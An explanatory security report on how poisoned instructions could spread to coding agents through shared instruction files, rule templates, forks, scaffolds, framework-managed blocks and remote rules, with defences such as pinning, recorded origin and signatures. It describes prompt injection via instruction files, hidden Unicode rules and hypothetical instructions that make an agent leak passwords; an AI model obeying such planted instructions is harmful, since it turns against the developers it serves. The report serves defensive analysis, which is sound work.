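# Shared Rule Templates and Common Instruction Formats as a Way to Spread Poisoned Instructions to Coding Agents

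## Instruction files for coding agents and the collections that share them

A coding agent is a program built on a language model that reads a software project, edits its files and can run commands. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI. The project is usually kept in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change to them. Many repositories now contain an instruction file, a text file in which developers tell the agent how to build and test the software and which coding conventions to follow. The agent loads this text as standing guidance, so nobody has to repeat it in each conversation.

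Developers often copy the text of an instruction file from sources such as a website that collects these files, another repository or a starter project. This saves work, but someone who controls a shared source can add a poisoned instruction, text that makes the agent act against the interests of its users, and projects that later copy from that source may copy the instruction too. How serious this security risk is depends on how much text projects share and on what an agent does with a hostile instruction once it has loaded it.

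### What an agent loads, and when

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the agent program has to send it everything relevant each time. The input usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the vendor's standing instructions. The same input also includes the instruction files, the user's request and the contents of any files the agent opens.

When a developer starts Codex inside a project and asks it to fix a failing login test, Codex reads its instruction files before doing anything else, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. It looks first in the developer's personal settings folder for guidance that applies to every project. Then it goes from the top folder of the repository down to the folder where the developer is working, taking at most one instruction file from each. It joins the files in that order and stops adding them at a default limit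 of 32 KiB, roughly five thousand words of English. The model receives the joined text along with the developer's request, even though the developer has not mentioned the instruction files and may never have opened them.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files in the working folder and every folder above it at launch, and places their text in a user message after the system prompt. It loads a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder only when the agent reads or edits another file there. A poisoned file deep in a large project can therefore go unread until a task takes the agent to its folder. Gemini CLI also searches folders as its tools reach them. Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files* explains that the program joins the contents of all the GEMINI.md files it has found and sends the result with every prompt.

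Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, offers finer control over when a rule applies. According to Cursor's *Rules*, a rule can apply to every conversation, only to files that match a pattern, only when the agent judges the rule's description relevant, or only when the user names it. Rules affect the chat agent but not Cursor's code completion.

Tools differ in how much of this they show the developer. According to GitHub, its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, does not display the added text, but a command lists the files it found and lets the user turn off individual ones. Gemini CLI shows the number of loaded files at the bottom of the screen and prints their full text on request. Developers can check what the model received in both tools, but they have to think to do it.

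When two instruction files conflict, precedence mostly depends on how the model weighs them, since both usually remain in its context. According to the AGENTS.md format's website, the file closest to the edited code wins, and an explicit request from the user overrides both files. Codex gives the closer file priority by placing it later in the combined text, but keeps the earlier guidance. Claude Code also joins its files, and Anthropic warns that the model may pick one of two contradictory instructions arbitrarily. GitHub defines no general order for Copilot CLI and advises developers to avoid conflicts.

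According to the same website, an agent will try to run the test commands listed in an AGENTS.md file. An instruction file can thus lead to commands running on a developer's machine, subject to the permissions the developer has set.

Prompt injection is an attack that places text in a model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. It works because the model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Vendors mark which parts come from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and train models to weigh those parts differently, but the marks are tokens in the same sequence and the weighting is a learned tendency that can fail. Language models have no equivalent of the separate channel through which a database can accept a customer's name without ever interpreting it as a command. Training can make a model less likely to follow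 a command that appears in the middle of a web page, but a hostile command is harder to recognize in an instruction file, where it looks like any other instruction, such as a request to run the tests. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and directs developers who need to block an action to permission settings and hooks, which Claude Code enforces in ordinary program code regardless of the model's output. The model may therefore ignore good instructions in the file, including a rule such as "never send data outside the company", which a poisoned line further down may cause it to disregard.

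### The main formats

Most vendors began with their own file name and later added support for their competitors' file names. Copilot is a family of products that differ in which files they read. GitHub's *Support for different types of custom instructions* shows that the cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers, reads AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md, whereas Copilot's code review reads none of the three. GitHub's pages are inconsistent about Copilot CLI. The overview lists only AGENTS.md as its agent file, while the more detailed guide to the CLI adds CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. The table below follows the detailed guide.

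Google is moving users of Gemini CLI to its successor, Antigravity CLI. Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* set 18 June 2026 as the date when Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and Pro and Ultra subscribers. Organisations with enterprise licences and customers with paid API keys keep their access, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026). Antigravity CLI still accepts GEMINI.md, but Flutter's *Antigravity CLI*, a guide for users of Google's app-building framework, recommends renaming the file to AGENTS.md.

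| Instruction file | Agents that read it in 2026 | Conditions | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Codex, Cursor, Antigravity CLI, several Copilot products, Claude Code, Gemini CLI | Claude Code: by default only if the project has no CLAUDE.md. Gemini CLI: only after a change of settings | OpenAI, Cursor, Flutter, GitHub, Anthropic, Google |
| CLAUDE.md | Claude Code, Cursor, Copilot cloud agent, Copilot CLI | Cursor applies it to every conversation | Anthropic, Cursor, GitHub |
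| .github/copilot-instructions.md | Copilot chat, cloud agent, CLI and code review | No code review support in the Eclipse editor | GitHub |
| .cursorrules | Cursor | Legacy format, due for deprecation | Cursor |
| .cursor/rules/ | Cursor | A folder of rule files, each with its own conditions | Cursor |
| GEMINI.md | Gemini CLI, Antigravity CLI, Copilot cloud agent, Copilot CLI | Legacy name in Antigravity CLI | Google, Flutter, GitHub |

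### Imports, symbolic links and pointer files

A team whose members use different agents may need the same guidance under several filenames. Keeping the copies identical is tedious, so many teams keep the text in one file and point the others to it. A pointer file is an instruction file that only links to, imports or refers to another one.

Teams build pointer files using imports, symbolic links or written requests to the agent. An import is an @ sign followed by a file path, which the agent program replaces with that file's contents before the model receives anything. As of June 2026, Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommended a CLAUDE.md that imported it on the first line, with any guidance meant only for Claude Code underneath. A symbolic link makes CLAUDE.md a file-system entry that opens AGENTS.md. On Windows, Git may turn the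 link into an ordinary one-line text file, so the agent loads a file name instead of the instructions. A team can also write a sentence in CLAUDE.md asking the agent to read AGENTS.md, but the program does not act on that sentence, so the model receives the text only if it opens the file itself.

Imported files can also import other files, up to four steps deep in Claude Code, so a short, innocent-looking CLAUDE.md can bring in a lot of text from elsewhere. Copilot CLI blocks references that lead outside the repository or, for a developer's personal instructions, outside their own folder. Claude Code allows outside files, but the first time it finds such an import in a project, it lists the files and asks for approval. Anthropic added this step to protect users from files that other people commit to a shared project. Imports that stay inside the project folder do not trigger it. Someone reviewing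 a repository therefore has to follow each chain of imports to its end to know what the agent will load.

### From Cursor rules to a shared format

The practice of keeping agent instructions in the repository spread with Cursor. In *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) collected 12,110 files named .cursorrules from 11,427 public repositories. The oldest file dates from May 2023 and the next from April 2024. New files began to appear in numbers in mid-2024, and the pace increased towards September. The median file size is 3.26 KB, and 68.5 per cent of the repositories have a single maintainer. Sun and colleagues read this as a sign of toy projects more than professional development. Their sample contains only public code, so it doesn't cover what companies keep in private repositories.

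A .cursorrules file has no prescribed structure, so published examples help developers who would otherwise start from a blank page. Two collections grew up around the format. The GitHub repository awesome-cursorrules gathers .cursorrules files for different languages and frameworks, and the website cursor.directory lets developers browse rules by technology and copy the ones they want. Both are public collections, meaning websites or repositories that gather such text from many contributors. In the March 2026 version of *Rules*, Cursor mentioned "crowdsourced collections and repositories online" as places to find rules from the community.

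Cursor declared the single .cursorrules file a legacy format in February 2025 and moved its users towards the .cursor/rules folder. Other vendors introduced their own file names around the same time, so a project that supported several agents needed several files.

AGENTS.md was created in response. OpenAI (2025) traces the format to its own need for a predictable place where Codex could find a project's conventions, build steps and tests, while the format's website credits a joint effort by OpenAI Codex, Amp, Google's Jules, Cursor and Factory. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and the current project page, Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md*, dates the first recorded change to 19 August. On 28 August, GitHub, a large competitor, announced in *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) that its agent had added AGENTS.md to the file names it already accepted,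 which included CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md.

On 9 December 2025 OpenAI handed the format to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that also hosts the Linux kernel. OpenAI set up the Agentic AI Foundation with Anthropic and the payments company Block, each of which contributed a project of its own. Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft joined the three founders as top-tier members.

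That day in December 2025, OpenAI and the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) both stated that more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had adopted AGENTS.md. Neither sponsor explained how it had counted, and the figure covers both projects that contain such a file and tools that can read one. It shows that the format had spread widely in under four months, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many projects a poisoned AGENTS.md could reach.

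The foundation looks after the format, which is little more than a file name and a convention about where to put the file. An AGENTS.md file is ordinary Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings and lists, and has no required fields. A project that copies its text from a collection doesn't have to record the source, author or version, and an agent has no standard place to look for them.

### What a rule template contains

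A rule template is instruction text that someone publishes for other projects to copy. Public collections hold many of them, and companies publish them too. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a recommended rules file and tells developers to copy its content into CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex or a new file in .cursor/rules for Cursor. The wording can stay the same because all three agents accept plain prose.

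The following template is an invented example, with the kind of lines that vendors use in their own samples:

```markdown
# Project instructions

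## Working habits
- Run the tests before every commit.
- Ask before adding a new dependency.
- Keep passwords and keys out of source files.

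## Code style
- Use TypeScript in strict mode.
- Prefer functions to classes.

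## Layout
- API handlers live in `src/api/handlers/`.
- Test the payments service with `make test-payments`.
```

The lines under "Working habits" would suit almost any project in any language. Those under "Code style" suit only projects that use TypeScript and share the same style preferences, which is still a very large group. The two lines under "Layout" are specific to one project, so anyone who copies the template has to rewrite them, or the agent will look for a folder that does not exist and run a command that fails.

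Developers therefore tend to notice a mistake in the last part soon after copying. The general lines work unchanged in any project, and developers have little reason to reread them, so an unwelcome addition there could spread from project to project for much longer.

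## How instruction text moves from one project to another

Instruction text enters a project either as a snapshot copy or through a live link. A developer who pastes a rule template into AGENTS.md makes a snapshot copy, which does not receive later changes to the source, including fixes. If the agent instead downloads the template from a web address at every start, the project has a live link, and changes made by whoever controls that address reach the agent.

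### Pasting from a public collection

Contributors post rule templates on websites such as cursor.directory, and the text enters a project when a developer copies it into an instruction file. The developer sees the text before any agent does, but few people read a long template line by line.

Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, reported for the company Pillar Security that attackers can write instructions in Unicode characters that a model reads but an editor does not display. The characters were also invisible on the GitHub page where maintainers approve new rules that contributors propose through pull requests. Since 1 May 2025, GitHub has shown a warning on files that contain hidden text, but a developer who copies the same text from another website doesn't get that warning.

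Official templates work the same way. If AWS corrects the recommended rules file in its GitHub repository, earlier users keep the old text until they copy the new version. Deleting a template from a collection prevents new copies but doesn't remove existing ones.

A pasted block can also set up ongoing updates to a project's instructions. One tool for sharing agent settings, anywhere-agents, gives developers a block to paste into their own AGENTS.md. According to its *AGENTS.md Reference*, the agent must then run a setup script before anything else in every session, and each run rewrites the AGENTS.md in the project's top folder, so a developer who read the block before pasting it has not read the files that later runs produce.

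### Forks, template repositories and scaffolds

A fork is a copy of a whole repository, including its history, that GitHub keeps associated with the original, or upstream, repository. The copy includes the instruction files that the upstream maintainers wrote or accepted from outside contributors. People usually fork a project for its code and have no particular reason to open AGENTS.md before they start an agent in the fork. Karliner states that poisoned rules often survive forking. The article describes no test of this, but it follows from how forks work.

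A fork receives upstream changes only when its owner synchronises it, using a button on GitHub or a Git command. This brings in everything that has changed upstream since the last synchronisation, which can include a poisoned instruction or the commit (a recorded set of changes) that removes it. If the fork's owner has edited the same lines since then, Git reports a conflict and a person has to resolve it. Deleting a public upstream repository leaves its forks in place, with the poisoned file still in them.

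GitHub also lets owners mark a repository as a template. Anyone who uses it gets a new repository with the same files but a history that starts with a single commit. The record of who added each line of the instruction file, and when, stays in the template. GitHub displays the template's name on the new repository's page but provides no button for synchronising the two, so the new project holds a copy of the files as they were when it was created.

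A scaffold is a starter repository or command that generates the first files of a project. The command for new Next.js projects, `create-next-app`, now writes agent instruction files too. According to Next.js' *Ship bundled docs in next and generate AGENTS.md in create-next-app*, developers can accept or decline them with a command-line option. Nx, a tool for managing repositories that hold several projects, includes a CLAUDE.md and an AGENTS.md in the new workspaces described in its version 21 documentation. Both tools' maintainers write the instruction text, which arrives among many other generated files when the project is created, and the developer does not have to read it.

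Companies and individuals publish their own starters, which Karliner lists alongside developer forums and pull requests as ways poisoned rules could spread. A starter has a larger effect than an ordinary project that copies the same text, because every project created from the starter receives the text too. Correcting the starter protects only projects created afterwards, unless a tool keeps updating the text in the older ones.

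### Frameworks that maintain a block in an existing file

Next.js is a framework for building websites. Language models have often learned an older version of it than the one a project uses, so they write outdated code. To prevent this, Next.js includes its documentation in the installed package and adds a short block to AGENTS.md that directs agents to it. In one test, agents passed every task with this arrangement, compared with at most 79 per cent with separate guides that an agent loads on demand. The test comes from Vercel, the company behind Next.js, but the result explains why a framework would want to write in a file that belongs to its users.

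The block enters the project when someone starts the development server with `next dev`. If the server detects a coding agent, it looks in AGENTS.md for a pair of comment markers that enclose the block. It creates the file if necessary, writes its text between the markers and leaves the rest of the file alone. If a developer deletes the block, the server adds it again on a later start unless the feature is turned off in the project's settings. Next.js advises developers to commit the block unchanged.

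The new text appears in Git as an uncommitted change, so a developer who checks the diff (the list of changed lines) will see it. But the developer doesn't have to check before the next agent session loads the file. The agent may also start the server and commit the resulting change itself.

The block originally behaved like a snapshot copy, in that the server wrote it if the markers were missing and never updated it. Next.js' *Refresh outdated agent-rules blocks on next dev and codemod upgrade* describes how existing projects kept the old text when the maintainers corrected the wording. The server now compares the block with the text in the installed package and rewrites it if they differ. The upgrade command also refreshes the block, using the generator from the newly installed version.

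This tied the block to the installed version of Next.js, so it changes when a project upgrades and stays the same when a project doesn't. Someone who published a malicious version could change the block in every project that installed that version and ran the server with an agent present. The extra danger is limited, since a malicious framework package can already run code on the developer's machine. Once a clean version is installed, the server restores the official wording between the markers, but it doesn't remove anything the malicious version wrote elsewhere in the file.

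Managed blocks can also contain instructions to run commands. Next.js has an experimental feature, off by default, that has agents prepare reports about problems in the framework. It adds a second block with instructions to run a command at the end of a task and follow the guidance it prints. If a sandbox (a restricted environment without network access) stops the command, the instructions are to retry with network access. The user must still approve each report before it is sent. However, a person reviewing AGENTS.md sees the command but not the instructions it will print, which come from the installed package.

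Turborepo, a build tool for repositories with several packages, keeps a similar block in the top-level AGENTS.md when it detects an agent. Existing projects opt in with a setting, and turning it off does not remove a block that is already there. Projects made from the default starter have the block from the beginning.

Nx leaves more to the developer, who has to run `nx configure-ai-agents` before it writes AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and related files. Nx's suggested prompt for having an agent do this includes instructions to show the diff for review and not to commit. A separate check, described in Nx's *configure-ai-agents*, reports outdated configurations without changing anything. Updates, including fixes, therefore arrive only when someone requests them.

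Tool-written blocks are still uncommon. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found them in 1.6 per cent of the instruction sets of popular repositories.

### Packages that bring their own guidelines

Laravel, a framework for the programming language PHP, extends this idea to packages by other authors. Its add-on Boost assembles guidelines for the packages a project uses and writes them into CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or the equivalent for the developer's chosen agents. According to Laravel, Boost replaces only the content of its own marked block in these files. Any package author can include a guideline file in a fixed folder, and Boost loads it when a user of the package runs Boost's installation command.

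The user has some control over this. According to *laravel-best-practices*, a package of such guidelines by jpswade, Boost asks which third-party guidelines to install and saves the answer in `boost.json`. When the installer runs without a person to answer, it includes only the third-party packages already on that list. The user therefore approves a package once, and Boost can then install whatever its author writes in later versions without asking again.

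Spatie, a company that publishes Laravel packages, distributes its coding conventions as a package for Laravel Boost. According to freek.dev's *Introducing Spatie Guidelines for Laravel Boost*, users get new text by running two commands, one to update the package and one to refresh Boost's files. Laravel also shows how to run the refresh automatically after every update by Composer, PHP's package installer. With that setting, a routine package update can change what a project's agents read.

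The transfer is even more automatic with *boost-guidelines* (maarheeze, 2026), a small plugin that searches all installed packages for guideline files and merges them. Few people use it (it had seven installations in April 2026), but it illustrates the design. With such a plugin, any package in the project could add instructions for the agent, including one that the developer installed for an unrelated purpose.

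Laravel tells developers that they may exclude the generated instruction files from version control because Boost can regenerate them. If they do, colleagues never see a diff of the instructions. After an incident, an investigator would also find no copy in the repository of what the agent had read, and would have to reconstruct it from the package versions in use at the time.

Withdrawing a malicious package from the registry stops new installations. Projects that already have it keep both the package and the text in their instruction files until someone updates or removes the package and runs the refresh.

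### Rules fetched from a remote source

Cursor can import rules from any GitHub repository the developer can access. The repository's owner writes the rules, and the developer gives Cursor the repository's address. Cursor searches the repository for rule files and places them in a folder for imported rules. The developer can open them there but does not have to read them first.

Cursor's accounts differ on whether an imported rule stays linked to its source. In an earlier version of its guide, Cursor promised that updates to the remote rule would appear in the project automatically. The later version omits that promise but still uses the word "sync". In the forum thread *How do you import Rules in the latest Rules settings*, Mark_Klimp asked where the import option had gone. Cursor replied that the import "was always just a copy" of the rule files. It recommended cloning the rules repository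 into the project by hand and running `git pull`, the Git command that fetches new changes, whenever the rules change.

In the forum thread *Remote Rule (GitHub) syncs to ~/.cursor but not to project directory*, Cursor also confirmed a bug that caused it to download some imported rules to a folder outside the project and never apply them. If the import is a copy, as the forum reply says, a team that trusted the earlier documentation could wait for a fix that would not reach its copy.

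OpenCode, another coding agent, clearly supports live links to instruction text. Its settings accept web addresses as well as file names. OpenCode fetches the text whenever it loads its configuration and gives up after five seconds. OpenCode's sample configuration points to a shared style file on the main branch of an organisation's GitHub repository. The downloaded text goes to the agent without becoming a file in the project, so changes to it don't appear in the project's diffs. Removing the text at the source takes effect the next time the configuration loads. OpenCode skips any address it cannot reach, so a team's useful rules can also disappear without anyone deleting them.

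Another tool, ai-rules-sync, adds symbolic links in the project to rules in a shared repository. According to ai-rules-sync's *Project-Level Sync*, a settings file in the project lists these rules, and the team shares that file through Git. A change to the linked rules reaches the agent without any edit to the project, but the settings file at least shows that the project depends on text from elsewhere.

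### Instructions for a whole organisation

Companies can also give all their developers the same instructions without putting a file in each repository. In Cursor, team administrators write these rules in a web dashboard. According to Cursor, its servers store the rules and synchronise them to every member. The rules apply in all the team's repositories and take precedence over project and personal rules. Members can switch off a rule unless an administrator has made it compulsory.

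An attacker would need to control an administrator's account, which is harder than submitting a template to a public collection. But a single edit would then reach every developer on the team, and a reviewer who looked only at the repository would not see it. An administrator can also remove the rule centrally. Cursor warns companies that use compulsory rules for compliance not to rely on them as their only security control.

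The table compares the paths. "Clean-up" means that the owner of the source removes the poisoned text there.

| Path | Who writes the text | When it enters the project | Does a person see it before an agent? | Snapshot copy or live link | What clean-up at the source achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting from a public collection | Any contributor | When a developer pastes it | Yes, except hidden characters | Snapshot copy | Protects later copiers only |
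| Fork | Upstream maintainers and contributors | At forking and at each synchronisation | Only if someone opens the file | Live link, operated by hand | Reaches forks whose owners synchronise |
| GitHub template repository | Owner of the template and its contributors | When someone creates the project | Only if someone opens the file | Snapshot copy | Protects later projects only |
| Scaffold command | Maintainers of the tool | When someone creates the project | Only if someone opens the file | Snapshot copy, unless the tool maintains the text | Protects later projects only |
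| Block from Next.js or Turborepo | Maintainers of the tool | When the tool runs and detects an agent | Not necessarily | Live link through the installed version | Reaches projects that upgrade and run the tool |
| Nx configuration command | Nx maintainers | When someone runs the command | If someone reviews the diff | Snapshot copy until the next run | Reaches projects that upgrade and run the command again |
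| Laravel Boost | Laravel and package authors | At installation and each refresh | Not necessarily | Live link through package updates | Reaches projects that update and refresh |
| Cursor's import from GitHub | Owner of the remote repository | At import | Only if someone opens the files | Snapshot copy, according to Cursor's forum reply | Nothing until someone refreshes the copy |
| Web address in OpenCode | Whoever controls the address | Each time the configuration loads | No | Live link | Takes effect at the next load |
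| Team rules in Cursor | Team administrators | When an administrator enables the rule | Only the administrator | Live link | Reaches all members |

### How far a poisoned template spreads, and how far the fix does

A poisoned snapshot reaches only projects that copy the text while it is poisoned, so projects that copied it earlier are safe. But the maintainers cannot recall the poisoned copies and usually do not know who has them.

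Suppose an attacker adds a poisoned instruction to a popular rule template, and the maintainer removes it a week later. The figures in this example are invented.

- During the week, 100 projects copy the template.
- Five of these 100 projects are starters.
- Each starter produces 20 new projects, which adds 5 × 20 = 100 projects.

In total, 200 projects are affected, and the maintainer's fix reaches none of them automatically. Half of them never used the original template, so their owners might read a warning about it without realising that it concerned them. If nobody cleans the five starters, the total will keep rising after the fix, and another 20 projects from each starter would bring it to 300. A project counts as affected here if its instruction file contains the poisoned text, even though an agent may ignore that text.

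To find copies of the poisoned instruction, the maintainer could search public code for a distinctive phrase from it. The search would miss private projects and reworded copies, and the owners of the projects it found would still have to edit their own files.

Live links can spread a poisoned instruction to more projects than snapshot copies do, but they also deliver the fix. Suppose that 1,000 projects, not counting the starters, have used the template since its publication, including the 100 that adopted it during the week it was poisoned. With snapshot copies, the other 900 keep their clean text. If all 1,000 had live links that refreshed daily, they would all receive the poisoned instruction during that week and the fix within a day of the clean-up.

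The type of attack determines whether exposing 1,000 projects for a week is worse than exposing 200 indefinitely. An instruction that makes an agent send out passwords may need only one session to succeed, so the number of projects matters most. An instruction that makes the agent write slightly less secure code does more damage the longer it stays. In the example, the live links create about 7,000 project-days of exposure (1,000 × 7), and the 200 uncleaned copies pass that total after 35 days.

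When an agent reads instructions from a web address at every start, an attack reaches it within hours, perhaps before anyone has noticed. The block in Next.js changes only when users upgrade, which gives the maintainers time to discover a bad release before most users install it, but also delays the repair. Repairing the instruction file doesn't fix the code that agents wrote under the poisoned instruction. Someone has to find and review that code separately, and replace any passwords or keys that leaked.

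### What a package dependency records and pasted text lacks

Software projects have long relied on code by strangers, and their package managers record which code they use. A typical JavaScript project lists each package by name, with a range of acceptable versions. A lockfile records the exact version installed and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the package's contents. If the contents change, the fingerprint no longer matches and the installation fails.

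These records make it possible to respond to an attack. When researchers discover that version 2.4.1 of a package is malicious, the registry can withdraw it and security scanners can search lockfiles for that name and version number. A company with a thousand repositories can find out in an afternoon which of them installed the bad version. The records do not make packages safe, and attackers have used packages in real campaigns to plant instruction files.

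When someone pastes a rule template into a project, the project's Git history shows who committed the text and when, but not which website it came from, who wrote it, or which version of the template was online that day. The pasted text has no fingerprint for checking whether somebody has altered it since. Scanners have no name and version to look up, so they can only search for suspicious wording.

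Instruction blocks written by a tool are somewhat easier to trace. The markers around the Next.js block name its origin, and the text includes the path of the file that generated it, so a reader can compare the block with that file. The lockfile records the package's version. But the markers are ordinary text that anyone can type, so they don't prove that the framework wrote the text between them.

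### Pinning, recorded origin and signatures

Shared templates could borrow several of these protections. One is pinning, which ties a project to one exact version of a source until somebody chooses to update it. A project that loads rules from the main branch of a GitHub repository gets whatever is on that branch when it loads them. If the address named a particular commit instead, the project would get the same text every time, and updating would require editing the address, which a colleague could review.

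Pinning protects a project from poisoned instructions added after the pinned version, but not from any already in it. If that version is poisoned, pinning also blocks the fix until someone updates the pin. Maintainers therefore need a way to learn of new versions, preferably a notice that shows the changed lines and requires approval before the update is applied.

Recorded origin would help most with snapshot copies. A comment at the top of the copied text would be enough to begin with, as in this invented example:

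```markdown
<!-- Source: example-org/shared-rules, typescript.md -->
<!-- Version: commit 4f2a9c1, copied on 3 March 2026 -->
```

In the invented case of the 200 projects, the maintainer could publish the identifiers of the poisoned commits, and a scanner could search instruction files for them. The scanner would find the 100 projects that came from starters only if the starters had kept the comment with the identifier when they copied the template. The comment can also be misleading, because an attacker who republishes a poisoned version can leave the name of a respectable source in it.

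A hash would expose that deception, because the altered text would not match the version it was presented as. Hashing a whole instruction file works poorly, however, because any legitimate edit changes the hash, and Zarzycki found that 81.8 per cent of the instruction sets had changed since their creation. Keeping the shared text in its own file or marked block, with the project's additions outside it, would solve this. Tools such as Next.js and Boost already separate the shared text this way so they can update it.

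A publisher can sign a template with a secret key. Unlike a hash alone, this digital signature lets anyone check that the text came from the holder of that key, as well as that it has not changed since. This would protect users from altered copies on other websites if they knew which publisher's key to expect, but not from a publisher who signs a poisoned template or an attacker who has taken over the publisher's account and key. If a public collection signed every submission, its signatures would prove only that the text had passed through the collection.

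Since AGENTS.md has no standard field for a signature, the simplest place for the check is probably the tool that imports or updates the text. That tool could reject a template that fails the check before an agent loads the file. Text that developers paste by hand would bypass the tool, but the project could catch it with an automatic check of instruction files in every proposed change.

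## How much instruction text projects copy

Two repository studies have measured how much instruction text public projects share. In one, 28.7 per cent of the lines in Cursor rules were exact duplicates. In the other, 3.4 per cent of projects with an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md had a paragraph that also appeared in the files of at least two other owners. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of lines and the second a share of projects, and they come from different kinds of files.

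### Duplicated lines in Cursor rules

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2026) searched for rule files in Cursor's newer format using Sourcegraph, a code search tool that covers public GitHub repositories with at least one star. They skipped forks and archived projects, which left 487 repositories. They then removed 86, for example because the files were not in English, were unrelated to Cursor, were exact duplicates or served only as templates. The remaining 401 repositories contained 1,876 rule files. These repositories averaged about 7,000 stars, and many belonged to well-known projects.

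Jiang and Nam noticed passages in the files that seemed to come from elsewhere, so they counted the lines that were exact duplicates. They found 19,917, or 28.70 per cent of the total. This implies about 69,400 lines altogether, or an average of 173 per repository, of which about 50 were duplicates. They report no minimum line length, so the count may include short lines such as "Use TypeScript" that developers wrote independently.

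A few repositories supplied a large part of the duplicates. The standard deviation was 164 lines per repository, more than three times the average. Jiang and Nam also calculated the share of duplicated lines in each repository, leaving out repositories that completely duplicated another, and these shares averaged 16.30 per cent. This average is lower partly because every repository counts equally, however long its files are. Suppose one repository has 900 lines, all copied, and nine others have 100 lines each, of which 10 are copied. Duplicates make up 55 per cent of all the lines (990 of 1,800), but the average share per repository is 19 per cent.

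Ten repositories had shares above 96 per cent. If their developers copied almost all of the text from one source, they would very probably have copied a poisoned line in it too. In a repository near the average, that would depend on which lines the developer picked. Duplicates were more common among lines that tell the model how to behave, such as a request to ask questions when a task is unclear, than among descriptions of the project. A poisoned instruction that reads like general advice would therefore be in the part of a template that developers copy most.

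Jiang and Nam also compared programming languages. C# projects had the highest average number of duplicated lines about the project itself, 61.14, with a standard deviation of 161.77. They suggest that C# developers copy rules from similar projects because their software is so specialised. However, the sample has only seven C# repositories. One repository with 428 duplicated lines and six with none would produce exactly these figures, so the result is not evidence about C# developers in general.

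Jiang and Nam traced some lines to their sources by hand. Papermark, a document-sharing application, had copied the line "You MUST use @trigger.dev/sdk/v3" from the repository of trigger.dev, a background-task service that it uses. Papermark therefore took instructions from one of its own dependencies without going through a package manager. The rule against duplicating code in another project, shadcn-table, came from other repositories in the same ecosystem. Other lines came from the public collection awesome-cursorrules.

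Examples in two other papers show the same kind of overlap. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a cursor.directory template for React Native, a framework for mobile apps. Sun and colleagues printed a representative .cursorrules file for a web project. The opening lines name different technologies, but below them both texts have the same heading and the same two rules, word for word. One rule is to write "concise, technical TypeScript code with accurate examples" and the other is to avoid classes. Somebody evidently changed the technology-specific line and kept the general ones.

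### Shared paragraphs in popular repositories

Zarzycki studied a different population, public repositories with at least 1,000 stars, a change within the previous 90 days and one of thirteen common programming languages. GitHub's search returned 22,854 of them on 16 October 2026. Zarzycki again left out forks and archived projects. 6,006 of the repositories had an AGENTS.md, a CLAUDE.md or both in the top folder.

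The census treats the two files in a repository as one instruction set and follows symbolic links and short imports, so that the same text doesn't count twice. Without this step, a project whose CLAUDE.md only points to its AGENTS.md could look like copying. This left 5,998 instruction sets with text, and their median length was 818 words. Zarzycki searched them for several signs of where the text came from.

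| Trace | How the census recognises it | Share of instruction sets |
|---|---|---|
| Generator signature | The opening line that Claude Code's `/init` command writes, or the headings typical of Codex's | 15.8% |
| Shared paragraph | At least 80 characters, identical in the files of at least three owners | 3.4% |
| Tool-inserted block | The markers that a framework or tool puts around its text | 1.6% |
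| Near-duplicate | Whole text with a similarity of at least 0.8 to another owner's | 1.0% |

Some sets have more than one of these traces, and 19.4 per cent have at least one.

Generator signatures are the most common trace, but they are weak evidence of copying between projects. When a developer runs `/init`, the agent reads the repository and writes a first instruction file. The opening line is the same in every project, but most of the rest describes that particular project. Zarzycki found Claude Code's exact opening line in 692 sets and Codex's headings in 146. Other tools leave no signature that the census could detect, so the real share of generated files is probably higher. Signatures were less common in the most popular projects (9.4 per cent) than in the least popular ones (17.1 per cent).

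The tool-inserted blocks are shared verbatim and have a known source. Zarzycki found them in 93 sets, 44 of which had the Next.js block. The other blocks came from Turborepo, Nx, Laravel Boost and an issue tracker called beads.

About half of the sets with a shared paragraph also had a generator signature or a tool-inserted block. The other 104, or 1.7 per cent of all sets, are the best evidence in the census that developers copied from each other or from a common template. Of these, 32 contain the same behavioural guidelines for coding agents. Zarzycki doesn't name the source of the guidelines, but has released the repository, path and version of every file, so others could compare when the 32 projects added the text and look for an earlier publication.

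These counts show roughly how many popular projects each source has reached so far. Claude Code's generator reached at least 692, the Next.js block 44 and the behavioural guidelines 32. An attacker would reach the most projects through the generator, but would have to compromise Anthropic's product first. The guidelines are probably an easier target if their source is a public template, and they still reached about one in 190 of the instruction sets.

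### How the same two files score under each measure

The following two instruction files are invented. They belong to different developers, and the second developer copied the first file and changed two lines.

```markdown
# First project
- Write short functions with clear names.
- Ask before you add a dependency.
- Never commit secrets or API keys.
- Run `make test` before each commit.
- The API lives in `server/`.
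```

```markdown
# Second project
- Write short functions with clear names.
- Ask before you add a dependency.
- Never commit secrets or API keys.
- Run `npm test` before each commit.
- Components live in `src/ui/`.
```

Leaving the headings aside, three of the five rules in each file are identical.

| Measure | Result for this pair |
|---|---|
| Duplicated lines, as in Jiang and Nam | 6 of 10 lines, or 60 per cent |
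| Shared paragraph, as in Zarzycki | None |
| Near-duplicate, as in Zarzycki | No, the similarity is about 0.43 |

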